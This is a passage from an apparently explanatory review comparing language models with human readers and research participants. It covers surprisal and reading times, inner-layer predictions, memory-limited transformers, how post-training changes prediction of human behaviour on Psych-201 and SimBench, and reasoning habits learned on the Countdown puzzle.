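Reading time depends on eye and finger movements as well as on understanding, so the result might have applied only to reading times. Lin and Schuler (2025), in *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly*, tested the same 17 models on brain scans. One set of scans came from 78 people listening to stories, and the other from people reading short passages. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen that lag behind brain activity by several seconds, so for the stories they spread each word's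 surprisal over the seconds that followed it. Larger models fit both sets less well, though the trend was less regular than for reading times. When they reanalysed the scans averaged across participants, the decline remained significant only for the stories.

Other measures of brain activity give a different result. Lin and Schuler mention studies in which larger models predicted brain scans better, but those studies used the models' internal activity rather than their surprisal. Models that predict text better also predict the N400 more accurately. The N400 is an electrical brain response that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears and is stronger for unexpected words.

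Timing could explain why reading behaves differently. In *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, Michaelov and Levy (2026) point out that readers usually leave a word within 250 milliseconds, and the brain needs 110 to 150 of those to prepare the eye movement. That leaves little time to work out how the word fits everything before it. Michaelov and Levy propose that the pace of ordinary reading depends mostly on n-gram statistics, the frequencies of short word sequences. Statistics for bigrams, or two-word sequences, give the probability of a word from the previous word alone.

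They first counted word sequences in six large collections of text. Single-word and two-word frequencies correlated best with eye-tracking times, and the correlation weakened as sequences got longer. They then compared three families of language models at many points in training. Models whose surprisals were closer to bigram surprisals also correlated better with the time readers first spent on a word. Across the three families and two sets of readers, the correlation between closeness to bigram surprisals and fit to reading times was between 0.97 and 0.99.

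This fits the timing of the decline in Pythia, whose resemblance to bigram and trigram (three-word) statistics also peaks at about step 1,000. But it differs from Oh and Schuler's explanation, and it doesn't account for the difficulty people have with famous names, because a bigram model would also predict "Presley" easily after "Elvis". Michaelov and Levy don't claim that readers ignore longer context. At their best, the neural models predicted reading times slightly better than the raw counts did.

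Results from Chinese readers show that the decline isn't universal. In *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained five models of different sizes on the same 30 billion tokens of Chinese and compared them on three sets of eye-tracking data. The table gives the average ΔLL for the total time spent on a word, late in training. Each row has a different number of observations, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

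| Readers' text | 14M parameters | 70M | 160M | 410M | 1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detective novel | 1,216 | 2,219 | 2,506 | 2,610 | 2,642 |
| News reports | 365 | 488 | 508 | 396 | 396 |
| Encyclopaedia-style articles | 100 | 103 | 100 | 68 | 28 |

The largest model was the best on the novel and by far the worst on the articles. Resemblance to n-grams doesn't explain the difference well. From the largest model's peak to the end of training, its correlation with trigram surprisal fell by 0.19 for both the novel and the news reports, but its ΔLL fell by only 3% on the novel and by 24% on the news reports. Zhu and colleagues suggest that genre might matter but note that they had only one narrative text. Genre alone seems unlikely to explain the difference, because Oh and colleagues found the usual decline among people reading an Agatha Christie novel in English.

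Surprisal also predicts reading times badly on "garden path" sentences, whatever the size of the model. In "The horse raced past the barn fell", for example, readers first take "raced" as the main verb and have to start again at "fell". Zhou, Stanojević and Hale (2026) describe this problem in *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty*, and they got a better fit by measuring how much a model had to revise its beliefs about the sentence's structure. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (2026) describes the standard test, in which researchers estimate from ordinary sentences how much surprisal slows reading, then apply that estimate to garden paths. If surprisal were the only cause of reading difficulty, the same estimate would work for both.

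Scale doesn't seem to improve the match with readers on difficult structures either. *STRUCTURALCOST* (2026) looked at verbs separated from their subjects by up to nine words. Larger models matched readers' difficulty at the verb no better than smaller ones, and the largest in each family did somewhat worse. A poor fit to reading times can therefore mean that a model predicts words better than readers do, or that readers have to do more than predict the next word.

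### Predictions from the middle of the network

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and all these comparisons except the ones based on internal activity use the probabilities from the last layer. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025) argue that looking only at this layer makes large models appear less human-like than they are.

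They used the logit lens. The last step of a language model turns the numbers from the final layer into a probability for every word. The logit lens applies this step to the numbers from an earlier layer, as if the network had stopped there. They applied it to every layer of 21 models, and repeated the analysis on 14 of them with a refined version that first adjusts each layer's numbers to suit the final step.

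The table shows the logit-lens results for three datasets, averaged over the models. The figures are ΔLL multiplied by 1,000. In the "maze" task, participants choose which of two words continues the sentence.

| Layers, by depth | Eye tracking, newspaper editorials | Self-paced reading, stories | Maze task, stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fifth | 16.5 | 23.6 | 1.6 |
| Second fifth | 17.8 | 23.8 | 4.3 |
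| Third fifth | 17.4 | 21.2 | 8.2 |
| Fourth fifth | 15.1 | 13.4 | 18.2 |
| Last fifth | 10.4 | 7.1 | 31.8 |

Early layers best matched ordinary reading, while late layers best matched reading in the maze task, which is slower and requires more attention to context. When the team compared models by their best layer instead of their last, larger models generally matched human reading at least as well as smaller ones. But larger models still did worse in several languages other than English, and on the maze task with stories.

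Choosing the best layer gives large models an advantage, since a network with 64 layers has more chances of containing a good one than a network with 12. Riccio and Maturo (2026) also point out in *The Depth of a Prediction* that Kuribayashi and colleagues chose the best layer for each dataset and measured its fit on the same data. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole result, though, because with the logit lens, typically around 80% of a large model's inner layers beat the best last-layer score in its family.

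It is less clear whether these layers resemble a human process. Kuribayashi and colleagues found that surprisal was close to bigram surprisal in early layers and became more sensitive to context in later ones. They suggest that early layers fit readers because people also make little use of distant context, given their limited working memory. But if reading speed mostly follows local word statistics, anything that computes those statistics will fit it, including a table of word pairs. The fit shows that large models contain human-like expectations at an intermediate stage, but not that people arrive at their expectations in the same way.

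Riccio and Maturo looked for a closer resemblance by measuring when each prediction settles. Their "resolution depth" is the average depth at which a word's surprisal changes, weighted by the size of each change:

D = Σ (depth of step × size of change) / Σ (size of change)

Suppose a network has four layers, so the midpoints of its steps are at depths of 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. One word's surprisal falls from 12 bits to 6, then to 4, and stays there. Its D is (0.125 × 6 + 0.375 × 2) / 8 = 0.19. Another word's surprisal stays at 12 bits through the first layer, then falls to 11, 8 and 4, which gives a D of 0.72. Both words end at 4 bits, so ordinary surprisal theory predicts the same reading time for both.

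In eight English reading datasets, people spent longer on words that models resolved later, even when the final surprisal was the same. Accounting for this improved predictions of reading time on data that the regression had not seen, beyond what the best single layer provided. The improvement was small, about a third of that from adding the model's uncertainty before each word, and it varied so much between datasets that the average was not clearly above zero. This is better evidence about process than a good fit from one layer, because it links how the computation unfolds to how long people take. But a word may be hard for models and people for unrelated reasons.

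How well each layer matches human reading also depends on the material. *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles* (2026) cites a follow-up study in which early layers fitted natural reading better and deeper layers fitted difficult sentence structures better. No single layer is therefore the most human-like for all material. The last layer determines the text a user sees, whatever the inner layers contain.

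### A transformer that forgets

These studies compared models that were already trained. A more direct test of whether a human-like process helps is to train a model with a human limit built in. Thamma and Heilbron (2025) did this with memory in *Human-like Fleeting Memory Improves Language Learning but Impairs Reading Time Prediction*. People quickly forget the exact words of a sentence as they read on, and some cognitive scientists think this helps children learn language because it makes them concentrate on nearby words and look for general patterns.

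A transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, has no such limit. When it processes a token, it gives every earlier token in its window a weight that controls how much that token contributes, and distance alone doesn't reduce the weight. Thamma and Heilbron multiplied each weight by a retention value B, which depends on how many tokens back the earlier token is:

B(d) = 1, if d < E

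B(d) = 1 − ((d − E + 1) / (n − E))^(1/(eα)), if E ≤ d < n

Here d is the distance, n is the length of the window, α sets how steeply memory fades, and e is about 2.718. E is the length of a buffer in which memory stays perfect, like the brief sensory trace people keep of the last few words. With a buffer of 10 tokens, an α of 2 and a hypothetical window of 110 tokens, the token 9 places back keeps its full weight. The token 10 places back keeps 57% of its weight, the token 59 places back keeps 12%, and the furthest token keeps none.

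The models were small, with 13.7 million parameters. They were trained on BabyLM, a collection of text designed to resemble what children hear and read, with a large share of transcribed speech. One version has 10 million words, about as many as a child encounters in the first two to five years, and the other has 100 million, about as many as a child encounters by age 12. The researchers trained the models in pairs that differed only in their memory, with the same starting weights and the same text in the same order.

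Their first attempt had no buffer and made the models worse. The models misspelled words because they were forgetting a word's first tokens before they had finished it. With a buffer of 10 tokens, the average loss fell below that of the models with perfect memory, by 0.0135 on the smaller training set and 0.0207 on the larger. These differences are about the size of the ordinary variation between training runs, but they were consistent across pairs.

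The forgetful models also did better on BLiMP, a grammar test that pairs sentences such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". A model passes an item if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Accuracy rose by 1.0 percentage point with the smaller training set and 2.3 points with the larger one. The models improved consistently on rules that depend on fairly nearby words, such as agreement between a verb and its subject, and did not get significantly worse on any type of grammar.

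The forgetful models were worse at predicting reading times. On the stories that Oh and Schuler used, ΔLL fell by 176 with the smaller training set and by 98 with the larger. On newspaper text, it fell by 17 and 18 respectively.

The earlier explanations don't account for this loss. One is that fit declines once models are trained on far more text than any person encounters, but these models were trained on a human amount, and both models in each pair were trained on the same amount. Another is that models memorise rare words and so predict them too well. If so, the fit should worsen most on rare words, which it did. But the regressions should also increasingly underestimate how long people spend on those words, and Thamma and Heilbron found no sign of that. The n-gram account doesn't obviously help either, since forgetting distant words should make a model rely more on nearby ones.

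The improvement in learning is easier to explain. Most grammatical links in a sentence are between nearby words. An ordinary transformer has to learn this from its data, while a forgetful one has it built in. Simple rules have the same advantage over flexible methods when data are scarce. Thamma and Heilbron expect the advantage to fade with billions of tokens of training data, because an ordinary transformer can then learn the pattern.

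Adding forgetting to a model doesn't make the rest of its processing human-like. Training adjusts all the other weights to predict as well as possible despite the forgetting, which can improve the model's predictions while moving them further from a reader's expectations. The forgetting is also a crude copy of human memory, which keeps or drops words depending on their meaning.

Later work makes the loss in reading-time fit look less certain. Thamma and Heilbron themselves cite two studies in which a preference for recent words improved the fit. Bu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static and Linear*, compared several kinds of memory limit in small transformers, using three training sets and six sets of reading data. None predicted reading times significantly better than ordinary attention. Restricting attention at each layer to the last two, three or five tokens made the fit significantly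 worse, which suggests that making a model more local is not enough to make it read like a person.

Bu and colleagues also tried relaxing the memory limits during training, much as a child's memory grows with age. One such model became better at grammar than any model with a fixed limit, but it didn't match human reading better than its fixed counterpart. Both studies found changes to memory that improved a model's grammar but not its match with human reading.

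### Word prediction and reliability

On rare words, the mismatch between models and people mostly reflects knowledge that people lack. A user who asks about an uncommon drug gains nothing from a model that finds its name as hard to predict as most readers do. The mismatch does matter to someone who wants a model of a reader, for example to find the difficult passages in a textbook. A smaller model or a model's inner layer may work better for that.

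Reading-time fit also isn't directly connected to task accuracy. It measures how well surprisal tracks delays of a few milliseconds in reading ordinary text, where no word is a right or wrong answer. Most of the models in these studies were base models, many from the GPT-2 generation. Kuribayashi and colleagues mention that instruction tuning has had opposite effects on the match with brain data and the match with reading behaviour. A user therefore can't infer from a poor fit whether a current assistant will give correct or consistent answers.

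The strong associations that make large models unlike human readers could still cause some errors. Oh and Schuler link their result to evidence that larger models reproduce more of their training text word for word. Exact recall helps with names and quotations, but it may hurt when a question resembles a famous one but has a different answer, as in the altered Monty Hall puzzle. The reading studies did not test whether models that match human reading less well make more of these mistakes.

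## What post-training does to the match with human behaviour

Most models in the reading studies were base models, but almost everyone who uses a language model uses a post-trained one. Post-training rewards answers that are correct or that raters like, so it should pull a model away from human behaviour wherever people are wrong or disagree. Two large studies seem to reach opposite conclusions. Binz and colleagues found that base models predict people's responses better than their post-trained versions do. On SimBench, Hu and colleagues' benchmark, instruction-tuned models took the 16 highest places. Both studies measure behavioural match in the broad sense, but the two teams obtained predictions from the models in different ways, which explains much of the disagreement.

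### A small loss in almost every comparison

Binz and colleagues used Psych-201, a collection of almost 26 million responses from hundreds of experiments. It is 3.5 times the size of its predecessor, Psych-101. Each transcript covers one person's whole session, including the instructions, and the model predicts each response from everything before it.

The team tested three families of models with public weights: Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3. They compared each base model with versions that had gone through instruction tuning, training to reason, or training to process images. The base model won almost every comparison, whatever the size of the model. To measure the loss, they calculated Cohen's d for each experiment and averaged the results:

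d = (average NLL of post-trained model − average NLL of base model) / standard deviation of the scores

The average effect size (d) was 0.11 for instruction-tuned models, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for vision models. By a common convention, even 0.2 is small. If the scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.14 means that the base and reasoning models' scores overlap by about 94%, and that a randomly chosen score from the reasoning model would be worse than one from the base model 54% of the time. If the scores in an experiment have a standard deviation of 0.5, the reasoning model's average penalty is 0.07 higher than the base model's, so it typically gives people's actual responses about 7% less probability.

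Nobody would notice such a difference in a single conversation. It matters more to a researcher who simulates thousands of participants, because errors in the same direction don't cancel out. The averages also hide differences between experiments.

The loss has grown over time in the one model family where the team compared generations. For instruction-tuned Qwen models, it was 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models kept improving, so the growing loss doesn't mean that newer models have learned less about people. The best predictor was the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, partly because the later generations have no public base models of that size.

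*Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of computation on base models by testing 85 models with the same architecture and training text. On Psych-101, the loss fell steadily as training computation rose a hundredfold, which means the models predicted people better overall. Computation explained 97% of the variation between models. But some human departures from a simple standard of rationality didn't become easier to predict with scale, including risk aversion and the habit of applying what one has learned about rewards in one task to a related task.

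Post-training reduced the match in every domain that Binz and colleagues examined, most of all in reasoning and psycholinguistics. The reasoning experiments include judging arguments, solving logic problems and spotting phishing emails. The psycholinguistic ones include deciding whether a string of letters is a word and saying what a sentence implies. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models do well on language tasks because they are models of human language, and that training for correct answers overwrites the shortcuts people use in reasoning. Their explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it. Their scores measure how closely models match people, not how often models are correct, so a worse score could come from better reasoning or from a new kind of mistake.

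### More certain, or certain of something else

A post-trained model might match people less well simply because it is more certain. If it kept the base model's top answer but gave it more probability, it would score worse whenever a participant chose something else. Binz and colleagues checked this by measuring how often each model correctly predicted the participant's response.

The check works because greater certainty alone doesn't change which answer ranks first. In the invented example below, 60% of people give a tempting wrong answer and 40% give the right one.

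| Model | Probability of tempting answer | NLL | Human responses it picks out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies people | 0.60 | 0.67 | 60% |
| Same favourite, more certain | 0.95 | 1.23 | 60% |
| Favours the right answer | 0.05 | 1.82 | 40% |

In the experiments with discrete choices, post-trained models correctly predicted fewer human responses than their base models did. Greater certainty alone can't explain this drop, so post-training must also have changed which answer some models favour.

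The prompt format doesn't explain the loss either. Post-trained models normally receive text in a template that marks the user's and the assistant's turns, but the main results come from prompts without one. When the team added each instruction-tuned model's own template, the match got worse, especially for Qwen3.

Further training on human choices improved the match, as the results for Centaur show, so post-training does not have to weaken it. Adding details such as a participant's age and nationality to the prompt made almost no difference.

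### SimBench and the advantage of large tuned models

SimBench tests how well language models predict the answers of a group of people. Hu and colleagues built it from 20 datasets, including opinion polls, personality questionnaires, moral dilemmas, gambles, joke ratings and general-knowledge questions. The participants came from more than 130 countries. About half of the test cases concern a broad population, such as American workers on a crowdsourcing site, and the rest concern a narrower group, such as people aged 30 to 49.

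Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best of the 45 models. Its score of 40.80 means that it closed about two fifths of the gap between an even spread, where every answer is equally common, and a perfect match. Ten models scored below zero, which means they did worse than an even spread.

Scores rose roughly with the logarithm of model size. The Qwen2.5 family shows how this effect of size interacts with instruction tuning.

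| Parameters | Base model | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8.84 | −12.04 |
| 7 billion | 8.75 | 6.36 |
| 14 billion | 11.92 | 20.75 |
| 32 billion | 12.27 | 23.76 |
| 72 billion | 13.34 | 27.61 |

Tuning lowered the small models' scores and raised the large models' scores. A small model may not follow the request well enough to produce sensible percentages, which would lower its score regardless of what it had learned about people.

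Reasoning before answering made little difference to the scores. With more reasoning effort, o4-mini's score rose from 27.77 to 28.99, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fell from 40.80 to 39.46 when it was allowed to reason. Asking the models to think step by step lowered GPT-4.1's score by 1.44 points and raised DeepSeek-V3's by 0.27. Hu and colleagues suspect that deliberation makes models too rational to predict people who rely on shortcuts, but the changes are too small to confirm this.

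The models predicted opinions and self-descriptions better than choices between gambles or in moral dilemmas. Even the best models often did worse than assuming an even spread of answers on conspiracy beliefs, on how funny people found jokes, and on Machiavellianism, the view that manipulating others is acceptable if it works. Hu and colleagues think that training a model to be agreeable makes it worse at predicting people who hold such views. This doesn't easily explain the results for jokes, which may be hard to predict because tastes differ and the dataset contains no information about the raters.

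### Where people agree and where they don't

Instruction tuning helped on questions that most people answer alike and hurt on questions that divide them. To measure disagreement, Hu and colleagues used normalised entropy, where P is the share of people who chose an option and k is the number of options:

normalised entropy = −Σ P ln P / ln k

Normalised entropy is 0 if everyone gives the same answer and 1 if answers are split evenly among the options. With two options, it is 0.47 for a 90–10 split and 0.80 for a 76–24 split.

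The team compared 13 base models with their tuned versions. On the questions with the most agreement, tuning raised the score by up to 40 points. The benefit shrank as disagreement grew and disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8, above which tuning lowered the score. The correlation between disagreement and the benefit of tuning was −0.942.

That figure describes averages over groups of questions with similar entropy, which hide most of the scatter. Disagreement, model and dataset together explained only about 17% of the variation in how far models were from people, according to a separate regression on individual answers. The direction of the effect is well supported, but a researcher couldn't predict from entropy alone whether tuning helps on a particular question.

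Hu and colleagues also used a mediation analysis to split the estimated effect of tuning into the part that comes from lost variety in the models' predictions and the part that doesn't. Tuning lowered the normalised entropy of the predictions by 0.11, and each unit of entropy added 15.60 points, so the lost variety lowered the score by 1.74 points (calculated from unrounded figures). The rest of tuning's effect was a gain of 6.46 points, making the total gain 4.72 points.

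Hu and colleagues attribute the 6.46 points mainly to better instruction following. But this estimate includes every effect of tuning except the change in entropy. It also includes a difference in method, because the team read probabilities directly from base models but asked tuned models to state percentages. The analysis supports the claim that losing variety worsens the match with human behaviour, but it doesn't establish why tuned models match it better overall.

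### Two directions of divergence

The usual explanation for the lost variety uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It isn't symmetric. If P is the target and Q is the model, the forward and reverse divergences are

D(P‖Q) = Σ P ln(P / Q)

D(Q‖P) = Σ Q ln(Q / P)

The forward version weights each option by its probability in the target, so it heavily penalises a model for neglecting an answer that many people give. The reverse version weights each option by the model's own probability, so it mainly penalises a model for giving answers that are rare in the target, and penalises it very little for leaving out a common one.

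In a hypothetical survey, 49% of people support a proposal, 49% oppose it and 2% do neither. The table compares two imperfect models of this two-peaked distribution.

| | For | Neither | Against | Forward divergence | Reverse divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0 | 0 |
| Even spread | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| One peak | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.24 | 0.58 |

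Forward divergence is lower for the even spread, which covers both camps but gives too much weight to "neither". Reverse divergence is lower for the model with one peak, although that model gives almost no weight to the answers of half the population.

Pretraining minimises the forward version, because the average next-word loss equals the forward divergence plus a constant that depends only on the text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that supervised training on example answers does the same, while the usual form of reinforcement learning minimises the reverse version. This form of reinforcement learning maximises

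average reward − β × D(model‖starting model)

where β controls how strongly training penalises a departure from the starting model. The best solution multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(reward / β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose that the starting model matches the survey above, that raters give "for" a reward 0.5 higher than the other answers, and that β is 0.1. Training then multiplies the odds of "for" by e⁵, or about 148, and its probability rises from 49% to over 99%. Without any penalty, as *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) points out, the best solution puts all the probability on the answers with the highest reward.

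The survey example shows two separate causes of lost variety. The first is the reward, which can remove one of the two camps from the target before the direction of the divergence matters. The second is reverse divergence, which makes the narrowing worse when the model can only approximate the target. Reverse divergence doesn't by itself force a model to drop an answer, because a model flexible enough to match its target exactly would have zero divergence in both directions.

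Developers can't simply switch to the forward version because, as *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) notes, it requires samples from the target. Human text provides those samples in pretraining, but in reinforcement learning the target exists only as a formula. The paper proposes an approximation that compares groups of answers.

SimBench's scores for the OLMo-2 family suggest that this account is incomplete. The table follows three sizes of model through post-training.

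| Parameters | Base model | After training on examples | After training on preferences | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 2.56 | −11.36 | −19.62 | −21.36 |
| 13 billion | 13.83 | −20.54 | 9.42 | 9.59 |
| 32 billion | 15.90 | 11.28 | 19.80 | 18.32 |

The score fell at every model size after training on example answers. This training minimises the forward divergence, which should preserve variety, but it can still narrow a model if the example answers are less varied than people's. Much of the fall may instead come from a change in measurement at the same step, from reading the model's probabilities to asking it for percentages.

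### Why the two studies seem to disagree

That change in method also explains much of the conflict with Psych-201. Hu and colleagues tested several tuned models both ways, and every one did much worse when the team read its probabilities directly, with many falling far below zero. Binz and colleagues read probabilities directly from every model. On this shared measure, the studies largely agree that the probabilities a tuned model gives to possible answers are a poor guide to what people choose.

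The large tuned models' advantage is that they can describe people on request, whatever answer the models would give themselves. Base models, which haven't learned to follow requests, had no chance to do this in SimBench. Binz and colleagues didn't ask for percentages, so it isn't known whether the large tuned models would have won on Psych-201 if asked for them.

The benchmarks also differ in that SimBench requires a model to predict how common an answer is in a group, while Psych-201 requires it to predict what one person will do. Suppose that 60% of participants press the left key, but one participant has pressed the right key ten times in a row. The group's percentage is then a poor forecast of that person's next response, and continuing the pattern is a good one. Pretraining gives a model constant practice at continuing patterns, whether or not they are sensible.

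Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, separated these two differences by reading probabilities directly from every model. They compared 120 pairs of base and post-trained models on 10,050 decisions that people made in games with several rounds. The games involved bargaining over money, haggling over a price, and deciding whether to trust a seller or whether to cooperate with or exploit another player. After they excluded pairs that couldn't do a task, the base model's predictions correlated better with people's decisions in 213 comparisons, and the post-trained model's did in 22.

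The result reversed for decisions without a history. Post-trained models matched human behaviour better in 57 of 71 comparisons on single-round games and 62 of 90 on choices between lotteries. The table shows that the reversal appeared even within the longer games.

| Game | First round: base wins | First round: post-trained wins | Later rounds: base wins | Later rounds: post-trained wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
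| Bargaining | 32 | 61 | 82 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 33 | 39 | 56 | 1 |
| Persuasion | 23 | 30 | 31 | 8 |

Shapira and colleagues argue that post-training makes models predict what people ought to do. In the single-round games, the standard of good play is the Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. People's choices correlated with it at 0.62, so a model that leans towards it predicts them fairly well, and post-trained models leaned towards it more than base models did. Once a game has a history, people retaliate, return favours and lose trust, and the single-round equilibrium is little help in predicting this behaviour.

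This pattern is evidence against the idea that post-training simply damages a model's knowledge of people, since general damage should have hurt first-round predictions too. When the team gave both models in each pair identical prompts, the base models still made the better predictions about five times as often as the post-trained models in the longer games. However, the people played against language models, mostly without knowing it, and might have behaved differently towards other people.

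### Is predicting people a skill in itself?

If a model needs knowledge and reasoning to predict people, then better models should be better at it, even if they no longer make human errors themselves. Hu and colleagues compared SimBench scores with five other benchmarks and found these correlations:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with SimBench |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning across many subjects | 0.94 |
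| GPQA Diamond | Advanced science questions | 0.86 |
| IF-Eval | Following instructions | 0.79 |
| Chatbot Arena | Which answers users prefer | 0.71 |
| OTIS AIME | Competition mathematics | 0.48 |

They conclude that predicting people depends more on broad knowledge than on narrow problem-solving. The figures fit this conclusion, but they come from only eight models. By a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from 0.69 to 0.99 for MMLU-Pro and from −0.34 to 0.89 for competition mathematics. These intervals overlap, so the difference between knowledge and mathematics could be chance. The correlation with MMLU-Pro is less likely to be chance, but model size may have raised both scores, since larger models are better at most things.

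A larger test by Ziems and colleagues gave less uniform results. It compared 35 base models on opinion surveys, psychology experiments and a study that followed Americans for over 30 years. The correlation between a model's general ability and its match with human behaviour ranged from 0 to 0.85, depending on the task. It was especially weak for opinions in populations that English-language web text covers poorly, such as what people in Myanmar think about work.

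Tests of newer models also give little reason to expect that general progress will solve the problem:

- In *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026), smaller models often beat larger ones at imitating how people handle passwords, scams and personal data, and newer models were only slightly better. GPT-4.1 Nano, one of the smallest commercial models, came first on attitudes.
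- *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* found no evidence that GPT-5.4 and other frontier models imitate human memory better than less advanced ones.
- *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) compared three releases of Llama on how answers to one questionnaire relate to answers on another. The newest release was the worst on two of three measures.
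- In *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026), models predicted people's actions from long records of their past behaviour. Claude Opus 4.5 did best with 44.55, most models scored between 32 and 41, and human predictors did substantially better.

Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, found that when frontier models simulated social science experiments, their estimates of effect sizes were off by an average of between 1.25 and 3.90 in Cohen's d. Too little variety in a model's answers can produce errors this large. Suppose a treatment raises people's ratings by half a point and the ratings have a standard deviation of 1, so d, the rise divided by the standard deviation, is 0.5. A model that predicts the same rise but a standard deviation of only 0.2 gives a d of 2.5, an error of 2.0 even though it predicted the average change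 correctly.

A model's ability to predict people therefore depends partly on its general capability. Knowledge helps it predict what a well-documented population thinks, but seems to help much less where behaviour depends on limited memory, inattention or one person's history.

### Reading times after instruction tuning

Instruction tuning has a less consistent effect on how well models predict reading times. Kuribayashi, Oseki and Baldwin (2023), in *Psychometric Predictive Power of Large Language Models*, compared seven tuned models with their base versions or close relatives, using eye-tracking data from newspaper text and self-paced reading of stories. With surprisal as the predictor, the tuned model fitted the reading times better in eight of 14 comparisons. Both tuned Falcon models had a better fit on both datasets, while the two GPT-3.5 models had a worse fit on both. Falcon's developers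 tuned it on examples alone, so training on human ratings may harm the fit more, but the models also differ in other ways.

A fairer comparison accounts for how well each model predicts text, because among base models of this size, worse predictors usually fit reading times better. Tuning made most of these models worse at predicting ordinary text. LLaMA-2 7B's perplexity, roughly the number of equally probable words it is choosing between, doubled from 76 to 153 on the newspaper text. Its fit to reading times should therefore have improved, but it got worse. Across all the models, datasets and three measures of expectation, tuned models fitted reading times worse than base models with the same perplexity in 32 of 34 cases.

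Tuning doesn't make a model's word predictions more like a reader's, even when it makes the model a weaker predictor. Kuribayashi and colleagues tried to improve the fit with prompts. Asking for simple grammar helped, in line with the theory that readers often settle for a rough understanding of a sentence, but small base models still matched readers better.

### Sounding like a person

Instruction tuning also makes a model's text easier to recognise as machine-written. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) had nine open models write replies to posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit in the style of particular users. They then trained a classifier to tell these replies from real ones. People tend to score close to chance at this task, but the classifier was right at least 85% of the time when the models had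 only a description of the user. Replies from base models were the hardest to detect. Llama 3.1 70B was no more convincing than much smaller models.

Giving the models examples of a user's earlier replies made their text harder to detect as machine-written, but also moved its meaning further from what the user had actually written. Each model then wrote 20 replies to every post. The most human-sounding reply was also the closest in meaning to the user's real reply only 5–10% of the time, compared with the 5% expected by chance.

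Closeness to one person's reply doesn't measure quality, since two people can give different and equally sensible answers to the same post. The result therefore doesn't establish a conflict between style and substance. The features that distinguished the models' replies from human ones included their emotional tone and how little abuse they contained, and most users of an assistant would not want those to become more human.

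### What the loss buys in accuracy

More correct answers would justify a worse match with people, but instruction tuning doesn't always produce them. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) compared base and tuned models on mathematics. On GSM8K, a set of school problems, the base version of Llama 3 70B solved 90.8% and the tuned version about 58% when the prompt contained no worked examples. With eight examples, the scores rose to 95.4% and 91.5%. Base models also did better on most tests using MedCalc, a set of medical calculations. Small models gained the most from tuning. On a harder set of mathematics problems, tuning raised Llama 3 3B's score from 29.0% to 67.2%.

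The scoring gave an advantage to models whose answers vary. Each model had 20 attempts at a problem and passed if any was right. A model that gets each problem right on one attempt in ten would pass 88% of them if its attempts were independent, but a user who asks once would usually get a wrong answer. A model that solves 80% of the problems on every attempt and never solves the rest would score only 80%, though it would be far more useful. Since post-training tends to reduce variety, this measure could favour base models even when tuned models are more reliable.

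The team also made each base model start its 20 attempts with different words, while the tuned models sampled at random and could repeat themselves. Results on the harder problems depended on the marking software. The base version of Qwen3-14B scored 10.8 points above the tuned version with one program and 0.8 points above it with another. The study shows that large base models can already solve many of these problems given enough attempts, but not that a user would get more correct answers from them.

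## Whether human-like reasoning steps improve problem solving

Post-trained models match people's answers slightly less well than base models do, but their problem solving can look more human. Reasoning models write "wait", check their arithmetic and abandon plans that aren't working, much as people do when thinking aloud. The resemblance is in the process, or at least the written part of it, so a model could have it without making any of the mistakes people make.

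Some human-like reasoning habits help models solve problems. Small models gain more from reinforcement learning if they already check their work and abandon failed attempts. But the training rewards right answers regardless of the steps that led to them, so it can also weaken human-like habits. In some experiments, steps unrelated to the problem worked as well as correct ones.

### Four habits in a number game

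In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) used the same reinforcement learning to train two base models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. Each model has about three billion parameters. Both scored low at first, but by the end of training Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

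The team linked the difference to four habits that expert human problem solvers also have:

- checking intermediate results
- backtracking, or giving up an approach that isn't working
- setting subgoals
- working backwards from the target

In one puzzle, the player has to make 32 from the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4. If each number is used once, there are 24 orders for the numbers, 64 ways to choose the three operations and five ways to place the brackets, which makes 7,680 expressions (many of them equivalent). A player might try 25 + 30 − 3 − 4, check the total, see that 48 is too high and backtrack. Working backwards is more efficient. Since 32 is 8 × 4, the player can set the 4 aside and make 8 from 25, 30 and 3 as a subgoal. That leaves 192 expressions to search, including 30 − 25 + 3. The player can then check that 8 × 4 is 32.

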